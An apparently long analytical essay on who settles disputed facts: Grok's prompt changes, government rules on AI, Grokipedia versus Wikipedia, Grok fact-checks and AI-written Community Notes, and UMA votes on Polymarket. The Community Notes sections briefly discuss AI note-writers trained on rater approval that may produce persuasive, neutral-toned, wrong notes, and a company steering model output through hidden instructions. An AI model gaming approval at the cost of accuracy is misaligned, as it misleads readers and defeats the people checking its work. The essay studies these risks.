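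xAI insisted that the July failure was "independent of the underlying language model", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports. Musk's own account was less tidy. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Instructions and training may both have contributed.

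These explanations come from xAI, and no outside investigator has confirmed them. Still, Grok's answers changed suddenly, which fits a change of instructions better than gradual learning from data. The July episode embarrassed xAI, which shows that an owner's instructions can backfire. All three changes were discovered because users noticed strange answers. An instruction to be slightly kinder about xAI would be much harder to notice, and finding it might take a test as large as Finke and Casper's.

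### What governments ask of models

Governments can also influence what models say by pressuring their owners. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity, even if the content is true. They also require providers to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate.

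The Chinese government defends the rules as protecting national security and the public interest. According to *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, supporters of national AI models argue more broadly that countries relying on Western models would import Western assumptions and lose some of their own culture. The commentary accepts that some worries about foreign control are valid, but warns that separate national models could leave countries without shared facts. It also reports that Russia's government has begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

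DeepSeek often declines to discuss sensitive Chinese politics, and journalists found that Russian models heavily censor questions about the war in Ukraine. American models have also given distorted answers to politically sensitive questions asked in Chinese. They may have learned this from censored text. If so, a government can influence a model without giving its owner any orders. According to the commentary, the evidence on all these models is still partial.

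In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which instructs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else. The stated reason is that the government shouldn't spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes, when users asked for pictures of them.

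Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, so the government is taking a side on a question it wants models to treat neutrally. A company might also find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate one for the government. However, the order lets companies comply partly by disclosing their system prompts and test results, which could help outsiders find bias of any kind. The Chinese rules reach much further because they apply to services for the general public and forbid particular political content.

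### Two encyclopedias

Wikipedia and Grokipedia allow a large-scale comparison of distributed verification with a single authority. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and anyone can see who changed an article and when. Its public rules ban original research and require editors to support claims with reliable published sources. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with articles that its model Grok had written or adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, but a language model decides whether to accept them (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*).

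Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", and research partly supports the charge of political bias. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that Wikipedia's articles on American politics leaned further towards the Democrats than those in Encyclopaedia Britannica, although the gap was smaller for articles with many revisions. Companies and public figures also pay people to edit articles in secret. In 2015, Wikipedia's volunteers blocked 381 accounts linked to one such operation.

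Sorin Matei and Brian Britt estimated that 1% of editors contributed about 77% of Wikipedia's content in its first decade. Wikipedia's judgments therefore depend on fewer people than its open membership suggests, and a committed minority may be able to wear down its opponents. But outsiders could measure this concentration and trace the paid accounts only because Wikipedia publishes its editing history. Nobody outside xAI can examine Grokipedia's writing instructions in the same way.

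*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 launch articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. About 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. The others differed more, especially on controversial topics. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but the two researchers did the comparison independently of it.

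They rated sources in two ways, using Wikipedia editors' classifications of 880 websites and scores from outside Wikipedia that combine several ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources that they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sources that they have blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |
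| Citations to sources that outside raters score at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia has an advantage when sources are judged by its own editors' ratings, because the editors discourage each other from citing sources they have rated poorly. If the editors are politically biased, their ratings may be too. The outside scores are better evidence, and they also favour Wikipedia. But most citations in both encyclopedias are unrated, so neither measure covers their sources as a whole.

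The ninefold difference in articles citing a blacklisted source exaggerates the contrast. Grokipedia's articles cited about twice as many sources, so each article had more chances to include a bad one. The worst sources were also a tiny share of the total. Still, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

Grokipedia also cited more than 1,000 shared conversations with Grok. It cited one in support of a claim in its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. A user in that conversation had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's answer included a warning that some of what it found was speculative. A reader who followed the citation would find only an earlier answer from the same AI system.

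The evidence that Grokipedia reflects Musk's opinions is weaker than the evidence about its sources. Its article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, prominently featured an accusation Musk had made against him. Triedman and Mantzarlis found other articles with a similar slant, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Hadad and colleagues studied articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that Grokipedia and Wikipedia mostly described the same people and events and the same relationships between them, though Grokipedia's introductions used more language of conflict on some topics.

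Grokipedia has changed since its launch. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles with Grokipedia's versions from September 2026. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's, while news reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia relied more on think tanks and advocacy groups, and posts and other informal content by private individuals made up nearly five times as large a share of its citations as of Wikipedia's.

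This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. The two teams studied different sets of articles, almost a year apart, and they also counted sources differently. Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive. These books don't count as academic in a ranking of websites, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted them as academic. Their categories describe who produced a source, not whether it is accurate. A government report can be more reliable than a newspaper article, for instance.

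The two encyclopedias may also affect each other. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe research by Leung and Strumpf on 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia's launch, views and edits rose on the Wikipedia pages that had a Grokipedia counterpart, and edits rose most where the two versions differed most.

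## One AI's verdicts and a crowd's notes on the same posts on X

Users of X can check whether a post is true in two ways. They can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly under the post as a single authority. They can also look for a Community Note, which volunteers write and X displays only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Some posts get both a question to Grok and a note, so researchers can compare the two systems on the same posts.

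### How the bridging score works

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, the platform used majority rule to decide which notes counted as helpful. In March 2022, it switched to a rule that gives more weight to agreement between people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

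Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the core of the new rule. It is a statistical model that predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's intercept + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

- The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general.
- The rater's intercept reflects how generous that person is. Someone who marks almost everything as helpful has a high intercept, so their approval does little for any particular note.
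- The product of the two viewpoint factors is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways.
- The note's intercept is the support that the other terms can't explain. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

The program receives no labels for who is on the left or the right. It sets all the numbers jointly to make its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, so people who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar factors. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), the factors closely match politics in practice, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

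Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint factor of −1 and 20 have a factor of +1. All are equally generous, the overall mean is 0.3, and a note needs a score of 0.4 to be displayed.

| | One-sided note | Cross-party note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Share of all raters | 80% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.5 | 0 |
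| Note's score | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

The one-sided note has more supporters, but viewpoint explains most of its support. The model predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from raters on the right. Viewpoint can't explain why three-quarters of each side liked the cross-party note, so the model attributes that support to the note itself.

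The program also pulls every score towards zero, and the pull is stronger on notes with few ratings. If it works like one extra rating that gives the note no credit, the cross-party note scores 0.375 after five ratings, which is too low to be displayed, but about 0.41 after ten, which is enough.

The score measures agreement between opposing groups, so a false note can score well if both sides like it, and an accurate one can score badly if one side rejects it. Some evidence suggests that displayed notes are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. All six of the paper's authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, which develops Grok. Notes on vaccines can also draw on authoritative medical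 sources, so notes on party politics may be less accurate.

### Speed, coverage and reach

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, took a 10% random sample of the fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok in January and February 2026. They left out deleted posts and replies, which Community Notes rarely covers, and looked up every note on the remaining 29,294 posts. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note, though raters had at least seven months to approve one. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

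Many of these posts needed no correction, so 3.3% understates how well Community Notes works. Among posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note, about 75% had no critical note, and the other 18% had one that X didn't display. So these posts lacked a displayed note more often because nobody had written a critical one than because raters disagreed.

Disagreement probably keeps a larger share of notes from being displayed in politics. Volunteers wrote notes on 20.2% of the posts about politics and government, but X displayed one on only 2.7%. For technology and AI, volunteers wrote notes on 15.2% of the posts, and X displayed one on 5.1%.

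The sample also favours Grok because it includes only posts that somebody had asked Grok about. It leaves out posts that misled every reader, since nobody thought to ask about them.

Grok's delay is measured from the user's question, so it leaves out the time between the post and the question. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. Users who wanted to verify a post typically asked Grok about six hours after it went up, and the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Grok's practical lead was therefore about 15 hours.

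Few people see Grok's answers. The median answer in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A displayed note reaches everyone who later sees the post. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But most popular posts have no displayed note. In Wack and Warren's sample, posts with one had received only 5.3% of all likes.

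### Why X never confirms a post

Grok called 51.4% of the posts true, counting only those it called either true or false. It gave a mixed verdict or declined to answer on about 22% of the posts it responded to. If the verdicts are roughly right, people who doubt a post are wrong to doubt it about half the time.

Wack and Warren had a model from Perplexity, another AI company, judge a sample of the same posts. It agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement shows that Grok was not simply confirming every claim, but it can't establish that the verdicts were correct, because different models often make the same mistakes.

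Community Notes can't tell readers that a post is accurate. Writers must classify each post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and X's scoring code prevents notes of the second kind from appearing under posts, whatever ratings they receive. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, 27.3% of the total. Raters marked them helpful more often than they did critical notes (60.6% versus 50.0%).

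X stopped giving these confirming notes a status in March 2022, explaining that raters often said the post didn't need a note. Wack and Warren checked this explanation against that year's ratings. Raters gave that reason in 11.2% of their "not helpful" ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for critical notes, which X continued to display. X later restored the other statuses for confirming notes but not "helpful", which a note needs to be displayed. X says it plans to allow that status too.

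The case for displaying confirming notes is weaker across all of X, where raters since 2023 have found them slightly less helpful than critical ones. A note that confirms a post's main claim could also make a misleading implication seem more credible.

Under the present rule, a post without a note may be true, unchecked or still in dispute among raters. Readers may take the lack of a note as approval. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. Professional fact-checkers also rarely rate claims as true. Only 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true", mostly because fact-checkers prefer to check doubtful claims.

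### How far to trust Grok's verdicts

Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. In 59.8% it referred vaguely to reports or searches, and in 9.8% it gave no evidence. To check most of its verdicts, readers have to find sources themselves. Community Notes requires writers to cite outside sources (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Request a Note*).

Among posts in Wack and Warren's data with both a displayed critical note and a true-or-false verdict from Grok, Grok had called about a fifth true. In 37% of the posts it called true, the note criticised the framing or a detail without disputing the main claim. Grok and the raters therefore contradicted each other on the main claim in at most about one in eight of all the posts with both a note and a verdict, and nobody has established which of them was right.

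For that, researchers need an independent standard, usually the judgment of professional fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren report that in a later version of the paper, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

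The 57.9% figure for Grok and the 59.3% figure for the professionals are rates of agreement, so they don't show how often either is right, or that Grok is as good as the professionals. Similar rates could arise if each fact-checker were right 72% of the time and Grok 68%, assuming that every post is either true or false and that all their errors are independent. Fact-checkers would then agree with each other about 60% of the time and with Grok about 58% of the time. But a majority of the three fact-checkers would be right 81% of the time, so even a model that matched one professional could be much less accurate than a small panel of them.

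Grok could also reach the same level of agreement with lower accuracy if it shared the fact-checkers' mistakes, for example because they all relied on the same faulty news report. With only 188 posts, a difference of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

An average score can hide poor performance in the situations where people most need help. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok during a flood of old war videos and AI-generated footage of fake strikes. A model could find little settled reporting, and many of the questions were about pictures. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the questions Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, so a model could do badly on these and still have a good overall score.

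People may also choose an AI fact-checker along party lines. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. If the two models answered political questions differently, Republicans and Democrats could tend to get different verdicts on the same claim.

### AI writers, human raters

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes. People still rate them, and the same formula determines which ones X displays. Li and Bakker ran one such system for three months. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts.

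X rated 13.07% of the AI notes helpful and 18.02% of the human ones. But the AI system could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes had 22, and the scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings. The AI notes' lower success rate could therefore be due to their late start rather than their quality.

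Li and Bakker tried to remove this effect in two ways, first by comparing individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes almost 10 points higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. Their estimates imply that raters far to the right preferred the human notes. This matters because, under bridging, high ratings from one side can't make up for lukewarm ratings from the other.

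They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged a slightly higher score, 0.21 against 0.18, and 2.40% of them earned helpful status, compared with 1.89% of human notes. Only the difference in scores was statistically significant. This comparison could still be biased, because raters could see which notes were AI-written and may have learned something from the first note before they judged the second.

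Raters credited the AI notes with better sources and more neutral language, but were also more likely to call them unnecessary (36.6% versus 25.7%), often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion. The system had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which suggests that Grok's trouble with war footage is not limited to its own replies.

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes. An experienced note-writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. The system then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written by early May and compared them with other notes from the same period.

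| Type of note | Rated helpful | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 14.1% | 12 |
| Human-written | 9.0% | 23 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

AI notes do better than human ones here, the reverse of Li and Bakker's result. This is probably because people can write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters see, while AI systems write about posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker test the writing more fairly because they mostly compare notes on the same posts.

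Feedback improved collaborative notes, but ratings start over with each version, and only 41% of people who rated the first version rated the second. Three-quarters of the posts had no other note, so these posts may also have been harder or less visible cases. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next.

The volunteers can suggest changes to a note, but the AI system controls the text. It adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source and 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. That preference seems sensible for a fact-checking note, but it leaves the system to decide which objections are factual.

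### Can the raters keep up?

The largest AI writer, Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI itself. Miller and colleagues report that it produced 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that X displayed. They also report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. If the additional notes are accurate, they address the system's main weakness, which is that most misleading posts have no note.

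Ratings have grown more slowly than notes. When Chuai and colleagues downloaded the public data in May 2025, it held 1.79 million notes and about 84 ratings per note. Wack and Warren's download from October 2026 held 3.13 million notes. Between the two downloads, the data gained about 64 ratings for each new note, roughly a quarter fewer than the earlier average. AI writers arrived partway through this period, so they can't be the only cause of the drop.

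X displays a note only after it has about ten ratings, and in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer. Li, De and colleagues had warned in 2025 that AI might overwhelm the raters in this way, although three of them worked on Community Notes and favoured letting AI write notes.

X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit per day, based on its share of helpful notes minus its share of unhelpful ones. If 15 of a writer's last 100 notes are helpful and 5 are unhelpful, the difference is 10 percentage points and it can submit about 50 notes a day. If the difference is 20 points, it can submit 500.

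The Community Writer also saves ratings by predicting how people will rate its notes. On the largest feed of posts in June, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts but submitted notes for only 8,981, and X displayed its notes on 946. Its models rejected almost nine in ten drafts before anyone could rate them. Another model can delete a submitted note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. This filtering let the Community Writer supply over half of the displayed notes while using only 22% of ratings.

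People still make the final decision, but only on notes that the models have let through. A model trained on past ratings may discard an accurate note because similar notes were unpopular, and no rater would know. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) goes further and proposes displaying notes as soon as an AI system predicts that a broad range of readers will find them helpful, then checking that prediction against real reactions. Corrections would arrive sooner, but the AI system would decide which notes readers see in the first few hours, when a post spreads fastest.

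Miller and colleagues see the results as evidence that people are satisfied with AI notes. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written note. They take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Volunteers may also have missed the post, or stopped writing because AI notes appear so quickly. If they stop for good, the system loses the people most likely to notice what the models get wrong. The paper measures success by helpfulness ratings, views and speed, and doesn't test whether the notes are accurate.

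### Gaming the score

Bridging makes it hard to get a note shown with fake votes from one side, but it lets a small group block one. In the example of 100 raters, the cross-party note has 15 right-leaning supporters. If three of them switch to "not helpful", its score falls from 0.45 to 0.375 and it is no longer shown, even though 72% of all raters still support it. Each rater can affect the result more when there are fewer raters on their side.

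*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates campaigns in which raters coordinate against notes with a particular slant. When about 20% of raters did this, they suppressed all the helpful notes with that slant and left other notes untouched. Someone monitoring the system could notice that such notes had become rare, but a decline might also have innocent causes. Twenty percent of all raters on X is a lot of people, but a campaign might need far fewer on a post that attracts only a dozen ratings.

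Getting a bad note displayed takes more planning, because the attackers have to look like people who disagree. One group could build a left-leaning record on unrelated notes while another builds a right-leaning one, and both could then approve the bad note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), one of whose authors was an intern on the Community Notes team, shows that coordinated groups can fake this kind of agreement under the core formula. X has added other defences to the formula, so the attack might not work on the full system. Neither paper shows how often anyone has tried.

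AI writers may learn to exploit raters even if nobody conspires to make that happen. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful. Li, De and colleagues warned that models trained this way might produce notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw a comparable failure when they trained a model against an AI judge, but they could detect the falling accuracy because they had an answer key. Community Notes has no answer key, so a rise in the share of notes rated helpful could mean that the notes have improved or only that they appeal more to raters.

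### One company behind both systems

The same company answers users' questions through Grok, sets the scoring formula for notes and runs the writer that produces most of the displayed notes. When users ask Grok whether a post is true, X treats the question as a sign that the post may need a note and can pass the post to AI writers. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes also cited a Grok page on X, compared with 0.4% of the AI notes. If Grok is wrong about a post, the same mistake can appear in its reply, an AI-written note and a human-written note, and a reader might count these as three independent sources.

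This lets the company influence what users believe without changing any individual verdict. It keeps confirming notes hidden, and it decides how much agreement a note needs and how many notes each AI writer may submit. These choices can matter even if they aren't self-serving. For instance, because confirming notes stay hidden, Grok is the only one of the two systems that can tell users a doubted post is true.

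Outsiders can examine Community Notes much more closely than Grok. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, and SpaceXAI has released the Community Writer's code. This let Wack and Warren count the hidden confirming notes and find the filter that excludes them, and let De and colleagues recalculate the scores. By contrast, outsiders noticed the 2025 changes to Grok's instructions because its answers became strange. If X altered the scoring formula to protect its owner but kept releasing the data, researchers could detect the change by rerunning the published code, though they could not reverse it.

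## How disputed bets are settled by token holders, companies and AI

The verdict in a prediction market decides who gets paid, whereas volunteers who rate notes on X have no financial stake in the result. During trading, the price shows how likely traders think an event is. Afterwards, somebody has to declare what happened, because if the price settled the bet, each side would bid up its own answer.

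Hayek's argument for prices therefore covers only part of what a prediction market needs. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) reviewed more than a hundred projects, and its definition of a prediction market includes a rule for declaring the outcome. Of two early designs from 2014, one had participants vote on the outcome and the other had trusted arbiters decide it.

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two largest prediction market companies. Kalshi, an American exchange, decides outcomes itself, while Polymarket's international platform settles disputes by vote. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026) reports trading of $141.9 billion on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026, about 73% of the industry's total, and $17.1 billion on Polymarket's international platform, about 9%.

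### From a proposal to a vote

According to PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle*, the international platform relies on UMA, a separate service that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. People who hold UMA's digital token act as its voters. Polymarket's rules set out the steps:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
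3. After a first dispute, somebody makes a second proposal, and a new challenge period begins.
4. If somebody disputes the second proposal too, people post evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Token holders vote over about 48 hours. They submit sealed votes on the first day and reveal them on the second.

A bet that goes to a vote takes four to six days to settle. Contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall don't go through this procedure, because a program can settle them by comparing two readings from the same price feed.

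Voters must stake their tokens, locking them up for at least a week, and each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. UMA's *FAQs* explain that an answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens. If no answer reaches that level, the holders vote again. Anyone who backs the losing answer or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake. UMA's *DVM 2.0* adds that these penalties go to the voters on the winning side.

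Polymarket told The Wall Street Journal in 2026 that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a vote. In a proposal to raise the cost of disputes, UMA said that most disputes weren't needed to correct an outcome and arose because somebody had proposed a result too early, for instance by naming the winner before a game had finished.

The 0.2% figure leaves out false outcomes that nobody challenges in time. Suppose a proposer would win $10,000 from a false outcome and lose only a $750 bond if somebody disputed it successfully. The attempt is profitable on average if there is more than a 7% chance that nobody will notice. In a busy market, traders on the other side have good reason to watch, so the danger is probably greater in markets that few people follow.

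### Rewards for matching the majority

UMA tells its voters that the correct answer is whatever the consensus of voters chose, and nobody at UMA checks the vote against a separate answer. The system relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If the question is who won the Super Bowl, every voter expects the others to name the real winner, so naming the real winner is the safest vote.

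The situation is different when voters disagree about how the others will vote. Suppose a voter has $100,000 of UMA staked, everyone votes, and a fifth of the tokens end up on the losing side. She loses $100 if she votes with the losing side and gains $25 if she votes with the winning side. She is 80% sure that the right answer is Yes, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that No will win. On average, she would lose $62.50 by voting Yes and $12.50 by voting No. Her own opinion affects her expected payoff only as a clue to how the others will vote. UMA's *FAQs* say that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority".

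Sealed votes stop people from copying each other directly, but voters can still look for signals. They discuss disputes on Discord before and during the vote. UMA.rocks, a startup that pools people's tokens and lets a committee vote with them, cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and The Wall Street Journal reports that some traders look to it for a sign of how the whole vote will go. A voter who wants to avoid the penalty can follow a large holder even if that holder is wrong.

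UMA reported that over the course of a year, voters failed to settle 14 disputes in the first round, where the leading answer averaged 45% of the vote. The second round settled 13 of them, with an average majority of 77%. UMA took this as a sign that voters converge on a stronger consensus. But everyone could see which answer had led in the first round, so voters would have had a reason to join the leader even if it was wrong. New evidence may also have appeared between rounds, and the averages don't show whether voters were responding to that or following the leader.

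### When a side bet outweighs the penalty

UMA's voters may also have bet on the question they are deciding. Suppose a voter holds 10,000 Yes shares on Polymarket, which pay $10,000 if the result is Yes and nothing if it is No.

| | Result is Yes | Result is No |
|---|---|---|
| She votes Yes | $10,025 | −$100 |
| She votes No | $9,900 | $25 |

If her vote can't change the result, voting with the winning side is worth $125 to her. Changing the result from No to Yes is worth $10,000. So even when No is the right answer and she expects it to win, voting Yes is profitable if she has more than about a 1.2% chance of changing the result. She would need a stake of $8 million for the penalty and lost reward to cancel out a $10,000 gain.

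A small holder will rarely have even a 1.2% chance of swinging a vote, so the danger comes mainly from large holders and groups that vote together. The penalty for a wrong vote is also small compared with what UMA pays for staking. Its *FAQs* give 17% a year as a typical return. A $100,000 stake earns about $47 a day at that rate, so a wrong vote costs roughly two days' income.

UMA acknowledges that the penalties are small and says its real protection is the token's value. If voters corrupted a result, the price would collapse before they could withdraw their stakes and sell. In the example, a 10% fall would wipe out the voter's $10,000 gain. This strongly deters voters from declaring that the wrong team won the Super Bowl, since everyone would know the vote was false. The deterrent is much weaker when both answers are defensible, because the price may hardly move.

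UMA's voting rule requires 65% of staked tokens to decide a dispute, although UMA says an attacker would need 65% of all tokens. If holders had staked half of all tokens, someone with less than a third of the total could decide a dispute. Anyone with more than 35% of the staked tokens could block a result.

### Who votes, and what they have at stake

Trades and votes are recorded on public blockchains, so journalists can compare them. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of the people who actively voted over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome, which the rules do not prevent. These figures are minimums, because a voter can also bet through an account that nobody has linked to them.

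Barron's (2026) found a much higher rate. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket bets that UMA voters had settled over four months, 36 had voters with active bets on the result, and those voters all voted for the side they had bet on. The rates may differ because Barron's looked only at disputes that reached a vote, while The Wall Street Journal seems to have counted all disputes, including those that ended with a second proposal.

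Votes are also concentrated among a few holders. The Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine holders control half the voting power. Under the 65% rule, those nine couldn't force a result by themselves, but they could block any result they disliked. The number of wallets is only a rough guide to the number of people, because one person can own several wallets and a pool such as UMA.rocks votes for many people.

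UMA and Polymarket deny that the system is corrupt. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told The Wall Street Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket said that UMA spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to one decision-maker, and it told Barron's that the penalties discourage incorrect votes. The penalties discourage votes against the expected majority, but as the example shows, a fairly modest side bet can be worth far more than the penalty.

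UMA.rocks removed a member known as Scout from its voting committee over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied. Scout told The Wall Street Journal that he often bet on disputes while voting on them. He defended the practice by saying that voters without bets spend at most five minutes on research, so the choice is between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest".

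Scout has a point that people look harder for evidence when they have a stake in the outcome. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates also search for evidence because they profit from a particular decision, but somebody else weighs it, whereas Scout was both advocate and judge. UMA could keep most of the benefit by letting traders continue to post evidence on Discord but barring them from voting on their own bets. The ban would be hard to enforce because most voters are anonymous.

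### Bad faith and bad wording

Voters who side with their own bets may still be honest. Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is No has a reason both to bet on No and to vote for it, so Barron's could have found the same perfect match even if every voter were honest. Comparing voters with and without bets on the same question would give better evidence, as would checking whether people bought their shares shortly before voting.

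In the best-known disputes, people mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what the contract meant. One contract asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called it a suit, while others said it lacked a tie or matching pieces. UMA's voters ruled that he hadn't worn one, and traders who had lost money accused large token holders of controlling the result. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected the accusation.

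Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the votes were for treating the truce as covering Hezbollah. In the $345 million dispute that Dina describes, the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities.

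In the Strategy dispute, traders had bet on whether the company, which holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, in the last days of May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. The answer should be Yes if the sale only had to happen by the deadline, but No if someone also had to be able to confirm it by then.

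Polymarket added a note to the contract saying that later confirmation would not count. Frances reports that the note appeared after the conflict had begun, and that traders accused the company of changing the criteria. Under Polymarket's rules, such clarifications can't change the basic intent of the question, and voters should take them into account. Voters want to match the majority and can expect each other to follow the note, so Polymarket can influence a vote without owning any tokens. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) called the dispute the system's largest test since the one over Zelensky's suit.

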